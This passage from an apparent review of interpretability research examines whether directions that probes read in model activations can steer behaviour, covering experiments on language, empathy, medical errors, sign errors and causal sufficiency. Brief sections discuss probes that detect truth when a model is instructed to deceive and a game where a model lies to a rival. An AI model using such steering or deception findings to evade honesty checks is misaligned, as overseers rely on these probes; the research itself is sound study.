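Wrong estimates seem to be part of the reason for the poor result. Seneque and colleagues compared cases in which the rule had correctly estimated the state of the unaided answer with the rest:

| Unaided answer | Estimate of its state | Cases | Average change in score | Lower 95% bound |
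|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to improvement | Correct | 28 | +0.626 | +0.196 |
| Open to improvement | Wrong or unresolved | 180 | +0.056 | −0.101 |
| Far from the boundary between outcomes | Correct | 22 | +0.403 | +0.041 |
| Far from the boundary between outcomes | Wrong or unresolved | 114 | −0.036 | −0.166 |
| All cases | Correct | 80 | +0.182 | −0.021 |
| All cases | Wrong or unresolved | 424 | −0.017 | −0.102 |

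The estimate was correct in only 80 of 504 cases, or 16%. The observers with more than 90% accuracy were predicting something else, so their accuracy doesn't show how well the rule could estimate the state it depended on. The table is evidence that better estimates would help, but not proof. Cases whose state is easy to estimate may also be easier to improve, and the lower bound over all the correct estimates is still slightly below zero.

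#### Knowing which action to take

Choosing an action requires more than knowing which prompts will improve. Seneque and colleagues report that 86.90% of the rows in their cleanest set of local effects met their combined criterion for a good response. In control tests, the figure fell to 31.50% when they shuffled the classes of effect and to 36.13% when they used a placebo measure, but it was 87.23% when they shuffled the actions within each row.

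If this control is comparable with the original 86.90%, as it seems to be, then it made no difference which action was paired with which result. Several actions might all have helped the same prompts, or those prompts might have improved for reasons unrelated to the action. Either way, the data are much better for identifying promising prompts than for choosing the right action for each one. Predictions of component signs had a similar weakness, since forecasts made for the wrong action were still correct for about three quarters of the components that changed. An observer can be very accurate by learning how prompts differ, but a policy has to distinguish between actions on the same prompt.

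#### Cases in which predictions helped

A narrower experiment in the paper did better. Before the model answered, a policy estimated how it would respond to each candidate text and used those estimates to choose one. The policy scored 0.91 and beat random choices of comparable texts; the lower 95% bound on the improvement was 0.035. When the policy could add more text, the score fell to 0.49 and 11% of the answers were harmful. In a related test, one fixed two-line instruction produced the wanted outcome every time, so the task may not have required choosing between texts.

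The search guided by SteerBoost also used predictions successfully, but under easier conditions. Fan and colleagues had a judge check each answer, so a wrong forecast led only to some extra computation. The high success rate comes from the predictor and the judge together, and a policy that has to commit to one action without checking the answer can't be expected to match it.

#### The authors' reply

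Seneque and colleagues claim that responses to steering are predictable and that some interventions work under particular combinations of model, prompt and settings. They don't claim to have built a working controller. They write that their observers "do not choose or validate an action", and they list control suitable for deployment among the things they have not established.

This is a fair answer to anyone who takes the 93.57% as evidence of control, but it defends the local effects less well. The researchers identified the combinations that work after seeing the results, and they acknowledge in the appendix that the action shuffle is not a decisive test of causation within a row. They suggest that a future policy should estimate the probability that each action beats doing nothing, along with the risk of a very bad result. Testing such an estimate would require held-out blocks in which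 the useful actions had already proved useful more than once.

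## Directions that can be read but do not steer

Once a probe has found a direction that separates wrong answers from right ones, researchers can add that direction during generation to see whether the wrong answers become right. Several studies from 2026 did both on the same model. In some, steering worked very well. In others, the output hardly changed or changed without improving. Inverted steering vectors fail differently, because their effects are strong but have the wrong sign.

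How much such an experiment shows depends on its controls. Any large push changes the text, so when steering seems to work, researchers need to compare it with an equally large push in a random direction. If steering seems to do nothing, they need a positive control, which is another intervention that did change the same measurement. Without one, they can't tell whether the direction has no effect, the code has a bug, or the measurement is too coarse to register the change.

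### Two directions that steer

*Steering the Language Axis* derived its directions from sentences with the same meaning in two languages. For each layer, it found the 150 directions along which the activations varied most and kept the one that best separated the languages. This choice does not depend on whether the direction changes the output, so the direction is purely for reading the language from the activations.

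Without steering, Qwen 3.5 2B wrote almost no Chinese in the English-to-Chinese test. Adding the direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same length. Steering the other way cut the share of Chinese from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%. These differences are too large to be explained by the general disturbance that any push causes.

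At a moderate steering strength, switching the model's language did little damage to its reasoning. On 200 school science questions, the model reasoned in Chinese 98% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%. Much of the loss came from 26 responses that never gave a valid answer. The model got 92.5% of the other 174 right. At a high strength, every response was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer, so the share of Chinese characters alone is a poor measure of success.

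A subtler direction concerns whether people sharing something they have made want recognition or criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair ended with identical words, but the sentence before them showed which response the sender wanted. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe told the two kinds of message apart with 100% accuracy on phrasings left out of its training, while a classifier that only counted words got 48%.

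Yet only 65% of the model's replies met the wish for recognition, and the rest offered unsolicited feedback. When Kwon added the probe's weights to the activations at layer 30, the share rose to 98%. On a sample that three people marked without knowing which replies were steered, it rose from 71% to 100%. An explicit instruction in the prompt raised the share to 93%. Only three of the six models in the study had such a gap. The others already met the wish in at least 82% of their replies.

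Random directions came much closer to matching the learned direction here than they did for language. Kwon steered replies to 24 messages both ways and counted those with feedback. There were 17 when steering towards criticism and 3 when steering towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference among 48 random directions of the same length was 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the learned direction produced a difference of 16, and the largest random difference was 15. The random directions averaged close to zero, so the learned one is unusual, but a random direction of this length can occasionally have nearly as large an effect.

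The same control showed that another apparent steering success was a null result. A probe could tell with 71% to 86% accuracy whether someone describing a difficulty wanted support or practical help, and steering towards support made the replies more supportive. But in the two models Kwon tested, the differences between steering in opposite directions were 6 and 11, while random directions reached 19 and 16.

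Steering towards recognition also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. The share of these requests that received it fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama 3.1 8B. Kwon argues that the vector doesn't simply turn feedback on or off, because it is almost at right angles to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But the angle between two directions doesn't determine what each does to the output, and in the Qwen models the practical effect is close to turning feedback off.

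### Null results and their positive controls

Four other studies found that steering had partial effects or none. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tried to correct mistakes on medical exam questions, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct invented answers to trivia questions in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tried to change how much risk Gemma 3 4B takes after a gain or loss. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) tried to make three models' replies more empathetic, distinguishing between sharing a feeling and showing understanding.

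| | How well the direction reads | Result of steering | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical mistakes | Balanced accuracy of 62.3% | No reliable gain in 29 set-ups | A trained network raised the same score by 2.8 points |
| Invented answers | AUC of 0.58 to 0.73 | 0% corrected | None reported |
| Risk-taking | Separates new prompts | Median change of zero | Moved a different measure slightly |
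| Empathy, shared feeling | Groups at least 1.3 standard deviations apart | 4% to 26% of the natural difference | The measure passed |
| Empathy, shown understanding | Groups at least 1.3 standard deviations apart | No measurable change | The measure was too coarse |

#### Medical mistakes

Liu studied questions that the model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. The probe told these mistakes from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common category. The abstract reports 71.6% as the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two categories), but the body of the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. A probe for the easier task of telling these mistakes from correct answers reached 81.5%, but steering with a strong probe of this kind didn't reliably help either.

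In the set-ups that Liu examined most closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With one typical vector, 32.0% of the wrong answers became right and 17.4% of the right ones became wrong. The model had started with 65.1% of 1,273 questions right, so it gained about 142 right answers and lost about 144. Steering lowered accuracy in several other set-ups, by 12.1 points in one of them.

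The probe's confidence had almost no correlation with the effect of steering on each question (−0.002). A reader therefore can't use the probe to decide when to steer, even though it carries some information about the mistakes.

Liu used two positive controls. The first used the same code to steer refusal, and refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline requests. This shows that the code works, but it doesn't show that any intervention on activations could raise the medical score, because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses, while a medical answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

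The second control is better because it changed the same score. Liu trained a small neural network, on the same kind of labelled examples, to compute a different push for each activation. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. This gain is fragile because the model's unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Liu also estimates that a single test had only about a 20% chance of establishing its result. So the evidence against fixed vectors comes from the 29 set-ups together, and it is much stronger against large gains than against gains of a point or two.

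#### Invented answers

Roy and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector at one layer, just before the first token of the answer. They tried six strengths in each model, and none of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any answers.

A correction rate of exactly 0% is suspicious because it persisted even when the models sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, where asking again should turn a few wrong answers into right ones. Lack of knowledge may explain the result in GPT-2 Small, which got 13% of the questions right, but it is a less plausible explanation for Qwen2.5-7B, which got 64% right. The experiment had no positive control, so a fault in the steering or scoring code would explain the zeros as well as anything else. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction is merely correlated with invention or the steering was badly calibrated. The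 experiment is therefore weak evidence that hallucinations can't be steered.

#### Risk-taking

People tend to take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still on paper or has been settled. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma that separated the two situations, including in prompts written by another model. They steered Gemma with this direction and asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or "on paper", and the median didn't change.

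As a control, they asked the model to label each situation instead. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of situations given that label from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. This effect is small, and it was found on a different measure with a slightly different version of the vector. A useful control would be a vector that did raise the wagers, such as one for recklessness. Until someone finds one, the null result could mean either that the model doesn't use this direction when it sets a wager or that no vector of this kind can change its wagers.

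#### Empathy

Jisun checked the measures before interpreting any null result. The main measure was a classifier that scores replies from 0 to 2, and Jisun tested whether it could separate replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones. For shared feeling, the two groups were 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations apart, so the measure could register a change.

Steering towards shared feeling raised that score by 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B, about 26% of the 1.10 difference between emotional and neutral prompts. The corresponding figures were 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma. Twelve random directions of the same length raised the Qwen score by 0.016 on average, so steering had a real but partial effect on the classifier's score. Six volunteers chose the intended reply in only 23 of 42 practice comparisons, so their judgements couldn't show whether people would notice the effect.

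Steering the model towards showing understanding changed its text but not the classifier's score. In a finer test, the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish between the replies in 16 pairs, each written to be equally warm but to show different amounts of understanding. Jisun therefore calls the effect of steering unmeasurable rather than zero.

### Features that a probe reads and features that the model uses

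A probe's direction can affect a model's output even when many of the direction's parts do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2 9B with an AUC of 0.98, even when the prompt tells the model to deceive. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations switched the model's answer between "True" and "False" on 18.1% of statements.

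The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, and asked which features were responsible. One could pick the features whose vectors lie closest to the probe's direction. But a feature adds to the probe's score only when it is active:

$$\text{contribution}_i = f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ its vector and $w$ the probe's direction. A feature with an alignment $w\cdot d_i$ of 0.9 that is never active contributes nothing, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 10 contributes 3. So the researchers also trained a selection that takes activation into account, by looking for a few features that together reproduce the probe's score. They removed 16 features at a time:

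| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 5% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0% |

The gradient here is the rate at which the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with the feature's activation. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False", so the changes don't come from broken text.

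The features closest to the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as the features high on both rankings, but changed half as many answers. They also made up more of the activation (13.9% of its length against 5.7%), so a weaker intervention can't explain why they changed fewer answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the angle to a probe doesn't identify the features a model uses.

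They don't conclude that probes are useless for finding such features, because the selection that took account of activation changed nearly three times as many answers as the geometric one and almost as many as the whole direction (first row of the table). It used no information about the model's answers.

The changes didn't make the model more honest. In a separate test of 16 features high on both rankings, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Removing these features makes "False" more likely whether or not the statement is false.

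### Plus and minus signs in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether locating a model's decision also makes it possible to correct it. It examines solutions in which a model writes one wrong sign and then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one, Qwen2.5-72B calculated a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it had written a minus instead of a plus.

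They collected 1,528 of these errors and 1,725 correct solutions from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were determinants of 4-by-4 matrices and integration by parts. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and directions, then recorded their predictions and pass marks publicly before scoring the other 2,253.

#### Which layers write the sign

To locate the decision, the researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign. At every layer, they decoded the residual stream as if that layer were the last, and calculated the lead of the sign the model went on to write (its logit minus the other sign's).

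In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the lead was largest in the last quarter of the layers. The same was true of most correct answers, except for Gemma's determinants. These models therefore usually write signs in late layers, whether the signs are right or wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much each layer itself adds to the lead. Layers 75 and 78 in Qwen push towards minus regardless of which sign the model is writing, and they call such layers stamps. Layer 79 in Llama 3.3 70B is an amplifier, because it pushes towards whichever sign is already ahead. All the stamps they found push towards minus, and the models wrongly wrote minus about twice as often as they wrongly wrote plus (1,037 errors against 491). Qwen also has a layer that pushes towards plus when the model is writing a plus, and Qwen's errors seem to occur when nothing opposes the stamps.

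#### Subtracting the minus direction

If these layers write a minus along one direction, subtracting that direction there should turn wrong minus signs into plus signs. As a control, the researchers subtracted random directions of the same size, which changed 1 of 923 wrong minus signs. They also steered correct answers, to find out whether the subtraction removes errors or just removes minus signs. These are the shares of signs that changed at the highest strength, with determinants first and integration by parts second:

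| | Wrong minus signs changed | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 81% | 95%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34%, 76% | 63%, 75% | 79%, 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39%, 54% | 59%, 37% | 10%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28%, 37% | 42%, 0% | 0%, no cases |
| Phi-4 14B | 3%, 4% | 1%, 0% | 4%, 0% |

The direction steers in four of the five models. On the held-out integration problems in Llama, subtracting it changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs. But it is not useful for correcting mistakes in general, because it represents "minus" rather than "wrong". In Llama's determinants, the same subtraction made 33 real corrections but also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs. It broke none of the 72 correct plus signs.

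Qwen's integration problems are the exception. There, the subtraction changed 13 of 35 wrong signs without breaking any correct ones, possibly because the correct signs had larger leads that the same subtraction couldn't overturn. Agarwal and colleagues do report that the direction moves errors more than matched correct answers. The test is worth repeating with more cases, since it included only 35 errors from one model.

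Mistral has the opposite problem. Subtracting a minus direction made most of its correct plus signs wrong, although it shouldn't turn a plus into a minus. The random direction had no such effect, so the cause is specific to the direction, not the size of the push.

The researchers also replaced one layer's activation just before the sign. Replacing it with the average activation from correct solutions fixed almost no errors. Replacing it with the average from errors broke 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral, but none of 130 in Llama. At the stamp layers, activations from errors and from correct answers are nearly the same, so the correct ones contain little that could fix a mistake.

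#### The model that did not respond

Phi-4 has the most consistently late decisions of the five models, with 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration errors peaking in the last quarter. It is also by far the hardest to steer. The researchers predicted this null result from the first batch of data, and 23 of their 29 predictions overall came true.

A stronger version of the intervention substantially reduced the written sign's lead in Phi, so faulty code can't be the explanation. But the lead rarely fell below zero, which it must do for the sign to change. For Phi's determinant errors, the median lead was 17.8 logits, and about fifteen late layers contributed to writing the sign. Adjusting the strength for each case changed about half of the signs.

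Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the type of layer predicts steerability, because subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Their table doesn't fit this well. Llama has the clearest amplifier and is one of the easiest models to steer, while Qwen has the clearest stamps and is only moderately steerable. The size of the lead and the number of layers involved seem to explain Phi better, though five models are too few to test either.

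The study also can't show that location is uninformative about steering, because location hardly varied: all ten combinations of model and task had mostly late decisions. The results do show that a late, well-defined location isn't enough. They concern only the sign itself, because strongly steered solutions often ended without a final answer that the researchers could score.

### Why a readable direction may not steer

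There are at least four explanations for these failures, and no single one fits every experiment:

| Explanation | Supported by | Counted against by |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers ignore the direction | Truth-probe features chosen by angle | Medical mistakes, minus signs in Llama |
| The direction also serves other computation | Minus signs in Llama, requested feedback | Output language |
| Wrong layer or strength | Communicative intent, partly minus signs in Phi | Partly medical mistakes |
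| Insensitive measure | Shown understanding | Shared feeling, large gains on medical questions |

The experiments on invented answers and risk-taking can't show which explanation is correct, because neither had a positive control for the measure that didn't change.

#### A correlate that later layers ignore

A direction can reflect a behaviour without influencing it, like the quantity in Kalman's circuit that can be read but not controlled. The truth-probe features chosen by angle are the closest example, since removing them changed the probe's score a lot but the answers only a little.

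Removing Liu's medical direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions, on a subset of the questions, raised it by 0.3 points on average. Later layers must therefore use something that lies along the medical direction, even though adding that direction doesn't correct mistakes.

#### Entanglement with other computation

Liu favors the explanation that the direction for mistakes overlaps with the computation needed to answer correctly, so steering along it damages as many answers as it repairs. As evidence, Liu reports that 88% of the direction coincides with one shared by three kinds of mistake. But that shared direction is the average difference between correct and incorrect answers, and equating it with the computation needed for the task is an interpretation.

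Liu contrasts this with the refusal direction, 99.9% of which lies outside the shared direction. That figure explains little, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have about the same share outside the shared direction and wouldn't steer anything. When Liu included refusal in the average, the contrast was much smaller, with 85% of the refusal direction and 34% of the medical-mistakes direction lying outside the average.

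Any disturbance could turn some narrowly wrong answers right and some narrowly right answers wrong, so equal numbers of repaired and damaged answers don't prove entanglement either. Adding random vectors of the same length and counting the answers repaired and damaged would help distinguish the two explanations.

The sign errors are a clearer case. The direction in Llama strongly affects the output, but correct solutions need minus signs too. In Kwon's experiment, steering removed requested feedback for a similar reason. In both cases the vector changes a property of the text that is appropriate for some problems or people but not others. Output language is easier to steer cleanly because a correct answer to a science question can be in either language.

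#### The wrong layer, strength or moment

The layer where a probe works best can be a poor place to steer. Kwon measured both in Qwen2.5-3B, where the unsteered model honoured the wish for recognition 65% of the time:

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Wish honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 60% |
| 24 | 100% | 67% |
| 28 | 99% | 100% |
| 33 | 98% | 88% |

Anyone who had steered only at layer 24 would have reported a perfectly readable direction with no effect. Choosing the steering layer by probe accuracy, as Roy and colleagues did, is therefore risky, although they also got 0% at the last layer. Kwon's first attempt at layer 24 used a difference of means instead of the probe's weights, so the kind of vector may have mattered too.

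Steering at the wrong layer is a less likely explanation for the medical result. Kwon's steering worked in Llama 3.1 8B at layers 14, 21 and 27, and Liu steered the same model at layers 11 to 19 with several strengths. But the two studied different behaviours, and Liu did not try layers after 19 for the medical questions.

Timing may matter more there. A probe that read the activations at the end of the question barely detected the coming mistake (54.4%, where chance is 50%), so the signal develops while the model reasons. A fixed vector starts steering before there is anything to correct. Liu also tried steering only when a probe indicated that the answer was probably wrong. The best version gained 2.7 points on 300 questions, which could easily be chance. This wasn't a good test of timing, because the probe had been trained on finished answers and rated more than 93% of the intermediate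 tokens as unlikely to lead to a correct answer.

#### An outcome measure that misses the effect

A measure can miss an effect because it is too coarse or because it has a threshold. The classifier for shown understanding is too coarse. It never predicted the middle of its three levels in 617 examples from a separate test set, so it would probably miss a modest improvement.

Counting changed signs has the second problem. If steering cuts a lead from 18 logits to 6, the sign stays the same, so the count misses the loss of two thirds of the lead. Agarwal and colleagues could see such changes in Phi because they recorded the lead as well as the sign. The studies of medical mistakes and invented answers scored only whether the final answer was right, so they would have missed a vector that made the right answer more likely but didn't make the model choose it.

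## What would show that a component is causally sufficient

Accurate prediction makes it tempting to expect control, by an argument with three premises:

1. A component of the activations predicts the model's behaviour on unseen cases.
2. A component that does this carries the cause of the behaviour.
3. Setting the cause to the right value produces the behaviour.

A component is causally sufficient for a behaviour if setting the component produces the behaviour. Held-out tests can support the claim that a component predicts a behaviour, if they avoid the leaks and shortcuts described earlier. But a component can predict a behaviour without influencing it, and even a component that is a cause may not be sufficient on its own. If a model refuses only when two components are both active, each is a cause of refusal, but switching one on doesn't produce a refusal while the other is off.

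### A perfect predictor that has no effect

Suppose an early layer computes whether a request is harmful and writes the result, 1 or 0, into two coordinates of the residual stream, $r$ and $c$. Later layers use $c$ to determine whether the model refuses, and don't use $r$ at all.

| | $r$ | $c$ | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | No |
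| Harmless request, $r$ set to 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Harmful request, $r$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Without intervention, $r$ predicts refusal perfectly on any prompt, old or new, but setting it changes nothing. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid r = 1) = 1, \qquad P(\text{refuse} \mid \operatorname{do}(r = 1)) = P(\text{refuse})$$

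The model refuses every request on which $r$ is naturally 1. But if 30% of requests are harmful and someone sets $r$ to 1 on all requests, the model still refuses only 30% of them.

A larger or cleaner test set would not reveal the problem, because $r$ and $c$ agree on every prompt. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point about refusal. An activation may predict refusal only because something in an earlier layer affects both. They also graded 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, and about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They graded by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the count reflects ambiguous wording more than mistakes.

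Steering with a probe can hide the problem too. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe would give $r$ and $c$ equal weight. Adding the direction $(1, 1)$ makes the model refuse more because it raises $c$, but $r$ looks important too because it is part of the same vector.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a real case in which perfect held-out accuracy doesn't settle what a probe reads. In this game, a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either. Two such probes for Llama 3.1 8B were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, their AUCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986, so one of them ranked the cases almost perfectly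 backwards. (The experiment concerns what the probes read, not whether the model uses it.)

### Four claims about a component

Only an intervention can tell $r$ from $c$, but interventions can support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Kind of claim | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| A large push along the direction changes the output | Sufficiency of the push | The prompts, layer and strength tested |
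| A push of natural size changes the output | Sufficiency at natural size | The same, and a fair measure of natural size |
| Copying only this component from a run with the behaviour reproduces it in a run without it | Sufficiency of the component's natural value | Everything else in the receiving run |
| Removing the component abolishes the behaviour | Necessity | Nothing else makes up for the loss |

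Each sufficiency claim in the table is stronger than the one above it, because it limits the intervention to something closer to what the model does unaided. Copying and removal are different kinds of test, and neither can replace the other.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that a component can be sufficient without being necessary, in a simplified model where components add up to a score and the sign of the score decides the answer. For example, two components might each contribute +1 in a run that answers "A", for a total of +2, and −0.5 in a run that answers "B", for a total of −1. Copying either component from the "A" run into the "B" run gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which changes the answer to "A", so each component is sufficient given the other. Removing either component from the "A" run leaves +1, and the answer stays "A", so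 neither is necessary.

In general, this happens because copying a component changes the score by how much the component differs between two runs, while removing it changes the score by the component's level in one run, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. In real models, later layers can also compensate for the removed component, which makes an important component look unnecessary.

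A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. In a model that refuses only when two components are both active, removing either one stops the refusals, but copying just one into a run where both are off doesn't cause a refusal.

Copying can also mislead when the component is a direction within an activation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that copying a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Later layers ignore the first, which varies with the behaviour, and use the second, which is normally 0. The activation is $(1, 0)$ in a run with the behaviour and $(0, 0)$ in a run without it. Copying the whole activation from the first run into the second has no effect, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Copying only the part along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$,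 and the nonzero second coordinate changes the output.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) quotes a measurement from that work in which copying one direction cut a logit difference by 46.7%, while copying the whole activation that contained it changed the difference by only 8%. A larger effect from the direction than from the whole activation is a warning sign of an illusion but doesn't prove one, since another direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated showed the same pattern.

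### Does steering recreate a natural state?

Most steering experiments test only a large push. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) also tested natural-sized pushes and copying.

They began with an edit that clearly changes the information a model uses in its computation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token for this bit, they edited the activation to match the opposite value, changing only 16 of its 3,584 dimensions, and left the written token unchanged.

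If the model computes from the edited value, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to that value. The model gave this result in 80% of test cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for 16-dimensional edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. An edit that only pushed the model towards a fixed answer would not have this effect, so the match is strong evidence that the edit supplies a state and not just an answer. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the figures were 93% and 94%.

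Models that weren't trained on the intermediate states failed this test, even though a probe could also read the bit perfectly in them. Their failure doesn't clearly show that they didn't use the bit. Under one set of rules, probes found almost no trace of the next state in these models, so the models probably couldn't compute it with or without the edit.

#### Function vectors at full and natural size

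The researchers then tested ordinary steering with function vectors, which are averaged attention-head outputs. Each test prompt contained ten worked examples with shuffled answers, and each had a matching prompt with the right answers. The task for Qwen2.5-7B was changing verbs to the past tense, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was translating English into Spanish. For 64 new prompts per model, they measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative.

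As a yardstick, they copied the final token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. This includes the last layer, so it practically hands the model the correct prompt's next-token scores, and it's no surprise that it worked on every prompt. Its average gain counts as 1:

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
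| Copy the activation at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the other task's vector, same length as full size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Add a random vector, same length as full size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Natural size here means the length of the difference between the two prompts' activations at that layer. The full-size vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In these two cases, steering supports the claim about a large push but neither of the stronger sufficiency claims. In Qwen, the direction is also in doubt, because the vector for the wrong task did slightly better than the vector for the right task.

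The one-layer copy may have failed because the researchers tried it at too early a layer. They added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but built them from attention heads in later layers. If those heads bring the task information to the final token, the activation at layer 7 doesn't contain it yet, so there is little to copy. The small natural difference at that layer fits this explanation. Shih and colleagues accept that the model may represent the task at another layer or position, and repeating the copy just after those heads would be a good test. The experiment shows that steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation at the layer where it acts, but leaves open whether some natural activation would be enough.

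The large push might create a task state that later layers maintain by themselves. To test this, the researchers added each vector and subtracted it at a later layer. In all 14 cases, this eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. By the time an effect survived subtraction, comparison vectors of the same size had also begun to affect the answer, so the researchers found no sign of a separate task state forming early.

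### Different vectors with the same effect

Finding a steering vector that works doesn't show that its direction is the only one that would. For example, if the later layers use only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, the steering vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ have exactly the same effect, although their cosine similarity is about 0.2.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a theorem about small pushes, where the change in the logits is the Jacobian times the vector. If the Jacobian $J$ sends some nonzero vector $v_0$ to zero, then for any number $\beta$

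$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv$$

and infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as $v$. The stated conditions are mild. The later layers must be smooth enough to have a Jacobian, the prompts must vary enough to reveal the trait, and steering must be able to affect the output at all.

However, the proof also depends on a $v_0$ existing, which the stated conditions don't guarantee. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so every direction could affect some logit a little. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, and two vectors are interchangeable across prompts only if the same $v_0$ has no effect on any of them. Exact equivalence therefore seems unlikely in a real model, but approximate equivalence is plausible.

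#### Experiments on two models and five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to the steering vector, and had classifiers score the answers to 100 prompts. With ten random vectors per trait, the average change in score was 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, below 0.2, their threshold for a negligible effect. But a difference-of-means vector is often much longer than 1, so the random vector may have been too short to matter.

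They also compared each difference-of-means vector with the direction along which activations varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. This is possible in the toy model, where $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ point in nearly opposite directions but have the same steering effect. However, the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, and this comparison can't rule that out because it leaves out the unsteered model.

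The logit results support the theorem less well. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did. These vectors clearly affect later layers, even if they don't affect the classifiers. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with one of the same length at right angles to it changes the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as adding a vector of that length. We would therefore expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if no direction were special, and the ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

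Their estimate of how many directions have no effect has a similar weakness. Over 200 prompts, Llama's activations varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But steering along a direction may change the output even if activations don't vary along it, as with the dormant coordinate in the copying example. They acknowledge that they didn't check the Jacobian itself.

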